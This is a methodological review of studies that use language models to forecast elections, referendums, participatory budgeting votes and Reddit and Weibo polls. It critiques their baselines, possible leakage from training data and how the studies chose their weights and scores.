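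Individual forecasts that came close are easy to find after an election. *Polling after the 2026 midterms*, by the Florida television station FOX 13, reports that the station's AI-assisted model predicted a Republican lead of 1.1 points in the race for governor. The actual lead was 1.3 points, and the polls had shown 4 to 5. The model used polls and the station's own turnout estimates as inputs, so this was not a test of a language model alone. A forecaster who is typically off by 6 points will still come within 0.2 points of the result by luck in about one forecast in 40. The station notes that one close result doesn't prove that a method works.

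### Forecasts made before the vote

If a forecast is made before the vote, the result can't be in the model's training data. The same is true of a survey conducted after the training data ended. Neruda and colleagues did not have this protection, because the training data of all four models ended at least two years after the Czech election. They report low errors for the parties' vote shares. As a check, they asked the models directly for the turnout and the result, and for the vote of an unspecified Czech resident. This shows what the models produce without any description of the voters, but not how much training data about the result influenced the answers for each described voter. The paper presents its contribution as a method, not as a successful prediction.

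*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) questioned models throughout the campaign, but many refused to predict who would win, so the researchers had to infer the models' expectations from their predictions of exit polls, which ask people leaving the polling station how they voted and why. A forecast obtained this way depends on the method of inference as well as on the model.

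Nor is it enough to run the model before the election if other choices remain open. Jiang, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *Matching-LLM*, simulated the 2024 presidential election in advance with GPT-4o and 6,571 respondents from a survey of 2020. They combined the simulated shares in each state with the average of the two previous elections:

forecast = h × past results + (1 − h) × simulated result

| Forecast for 2024 | Republican electoral votes |
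|---|---|
| Past results only | 291 |
| Simulation only | 319 |
| Combination, with h = 0.82 | 310 |
| Actual result | 312 |

All three forecasts were right about the winner, and the combination came within two electoral votes of the result. But it got two states wrong, as did the forecast from past results alone. Every state has at least three electoral votes, so one error must have favoured the Republicans and the other the Democrats, and because they partly cancelled out, the total makes the combination look more accurate than it was.

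The choice of weight is also a problem. Fitting the method to the 2020 election gave a best value of 0.90 for h, the weight on past elections, with a 95 percent interval from 0.82 to 0.97. Jiang and colleagues used 0.82 to give the simulation more influence. They report that they did not use the 2024 results to fit the weight, but they did not preregister the study, so readers have no independent evidence that they chose 0.82 before the result was known. Even with this lower value, past elections make up 82 percent of the forecast, so the last result belongs in every such comparison.

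The same team also applied a version of the method to a German election, with a separate adjustment for each party, and again ran the simulation before the vote. Neruda and colleagues note that nearly all election simulations with language models concern the United States. In a largely proportional system such as Germany's, the parties' shares matter more than which party comes first, so a test there should score the shares. In work on Victoria, Alexander examines which features of a simulation change the forecast and what forecasters should therefore disclose.

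Referendums avoid the problem of bundling, because voters decide one question at a time. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) assembled 48 Swiss federal votes from March 2021 to March 2026, with the results for the country and each canton, the official explanations in four languages and the recommendations of six parties. The winning side received between 50.4 and 84.1 percent of the vote. The study uses this data to find out which parties' positions models resemble, but it would also suit a prediction test well. A tester could have a model forecast the share of yes votes in each canton, but only for referendums held after the model's training data ended. A new question has no previous result, so the baseline forecast could be the combined share of the vote that the parties recommending yes won at the last election.

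### Choices between single proposals

Online participation projects can record each person's choices, so researchers can test predictions about both groups and individuals without relying on anyone's memory. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) describes an early test of this kind. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers on a website made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants, along with traits such as their age, education and political orientation, and had the models predict the choices of the other half.

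The best model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, predicted 76.7 percent of the choices correctly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted 70.4 percent. Guessing would get half right. The main baseline was a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models did better than this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. When participants on the left chose one of Lula's proposals, for example, every model was right at least 80 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the rule.

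Beating the bundle rule shows that policy preferences do not simply follow party lines, but the models may still have learned little about individuals, because some proposals are popular with nearly everyone and the models can learn which ones from the training data. A stronger baseline would always pick the proposal that the training participants liked better overall, the equivalent of the item mean. When both proposals came from the same candidate, the models were right 65 to 77 percent of the time. Gudiño and colleagues take this as a sign of knowledge beyond party lines, but general popularity could also explain it.

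For the group-level test, they calculated each proposal's win rate:

Wᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ / Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the number of times participants chose proposal *i* over proposal *j*. A proposal that appeared in 40 pairs and won 30 of them has a win rate of 0.75. The win rate resembles the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it, but the win rate also works when each person has compared only some of the options.

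Proposals' win rates among a random 5 percent of participants explained about 30 percent of the variance in their win rates among all 267. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75 percent. With a 25 percent sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. The 5 percent sample left a lot of room for improvement because it had only about 13 people, and each proposal appeared in only about 13 of their comparisons. The gain hardly depended on which traits the researchers included in the descriptions. This fits the idea that the models mostly learned which proposals are popular.

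The target population in this test is the 267 volunteers, not Brazilians as a whole. Among the volunteers, the models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. Some models also changed their predictions in more than 30 percent of cases when the two proposals swapped places.

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) tested models, without fine-tuning them, on participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. In an experiment, 180 university students in Zurich had chosen among 24 urban projects. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) each voted 180 times in the role of a student. Some prompts added a persona with the district, interests and priorities that a real participant had reported.

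The researchers compared the two rankings of all projects with Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For individuals, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of projects that both the person and the model chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. The last row of the table is this report's own calculation for two voters who each pick five projects at random.

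| Voter | Collective ranking (tau) | Individual votes (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with persona | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 | −0.04 | 0.14 |
| Llama 2 with persona | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0.13 |

When the model and a student each pick five projects, a Jaccard index of 0.30 means between two and three shared projects, compared with one by chance. Personas helped in predicting both groups and individuals, but they contain people's own statements about what they want funded, which are close to the votes being predicted. GPT-4 also relied on the personas too heavily. Real students gave only about half their votes to their own district or favourite type of project, while GPT-4 with a persona gave a larger share.

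The study also varied the voting method. When voters could approve any number of projects, students approved a median of 10, GPT-4 approved 5 and Llama 2 approved 7. Across four methods, including approving exactly five projects and distributing ten points, the average tau between collective rankings was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and about 0.45 for Llama 2. The students' 0.81 is a useful baseline for the 0.54 in the table because it shows how much the ranking changes when the same people fill in a different ballot. When the list of projects was reversed, Llama 2's new ranking had a tau of −0.2 with its original one. Each simulated voter still gave a convincing reason for its choices, so the problem was visible only in the totals.

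Both studies used models that are now old. The later work in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* studies parties rather than citizens. It simulates members of the Swiss parliament from their legislative records and lets those of the same party deliberate. It then tests representation by checking whether the resulting statements cover more of the views within the party than its official communications do. Predicting how citizens vote on new proposals remains the less developed part of this research.

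### Polls on Reddit and Weibo

Social media polls provide votes on everyday subjects, but the voters choose both to use the platform and to answer the poll. If 30 percent of users worry that AI will take their job and they are twice as likely as others to answer a poll about it, the poll will show 46 percent. Survey researchers can correct for some of this with weights, but a public poll usually doesn't record who took part. A model tested on such a poll is therefore scored on predicting what the people who clicked chose, not what any population thinks.

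In *MindVote* (2026), Mao, Tao and Wang built a benchmark from polls on Reddit and on Weibo, a Chinese social network. It has 1,959 different polls, each with a machine translation, for a total of 3,918. They removed advertisements, near-duplicates, toxic content, polls with 100 votes or fewer, and polls whose options have no natural order. They had 15 models predict each option's share of the votes from the question and information about the platform and topic.

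OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 0.892, on a scale defined as 1 minus the earth mover's distance. Predicting equal shares for every option scored 0.701, and repeated samples of the real votes scored 0.972, so o3 closed about 70 percent of the gap between them. It named the most popular option in 58 percent of the polls, compared with 31 percent for the equal-shares baseline. The polls were public and date from 2019 to 2025, so some may have been in the training data.

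The paper's main finding is that three of the models Suh and colleagues had fine-tuned on Pew's surveys did worse than general-purpose versions of the same models.

| Model | Score, general version | Score, survey-tuned version | Most popular option named, general | Most popular option named, survey-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70 billion) | 0.844 | 0.805 | 46.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 0.807 | 0.774 | 36.9% | 37.8% |
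| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.808 | 0.782 | 36.5% | 37.0% |

Mao and colleagues conclude that training on surveys impairs predictions for social media, but their comparison does not isolate that effect. The general versions had been trained to follow instructions, while the survey-tuned ones started from base models without that training. The test favoured models that follow instructions well, because it required step-by-step reasoning and an answer in a fixed computer-readable format. A fair test would compare each survey-tuned model with its own base model, using the probabilities each assigns to the answer options. Two of the three tuned models also named the most popular option slightly more often than the general versions, so whether survey training appears to help or hurt depends on whether the test scores only the top option or the whole distribution. The result is still a good reason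 not to assume that a model's gains on Pew's questions will carry over to votes elsewhere.
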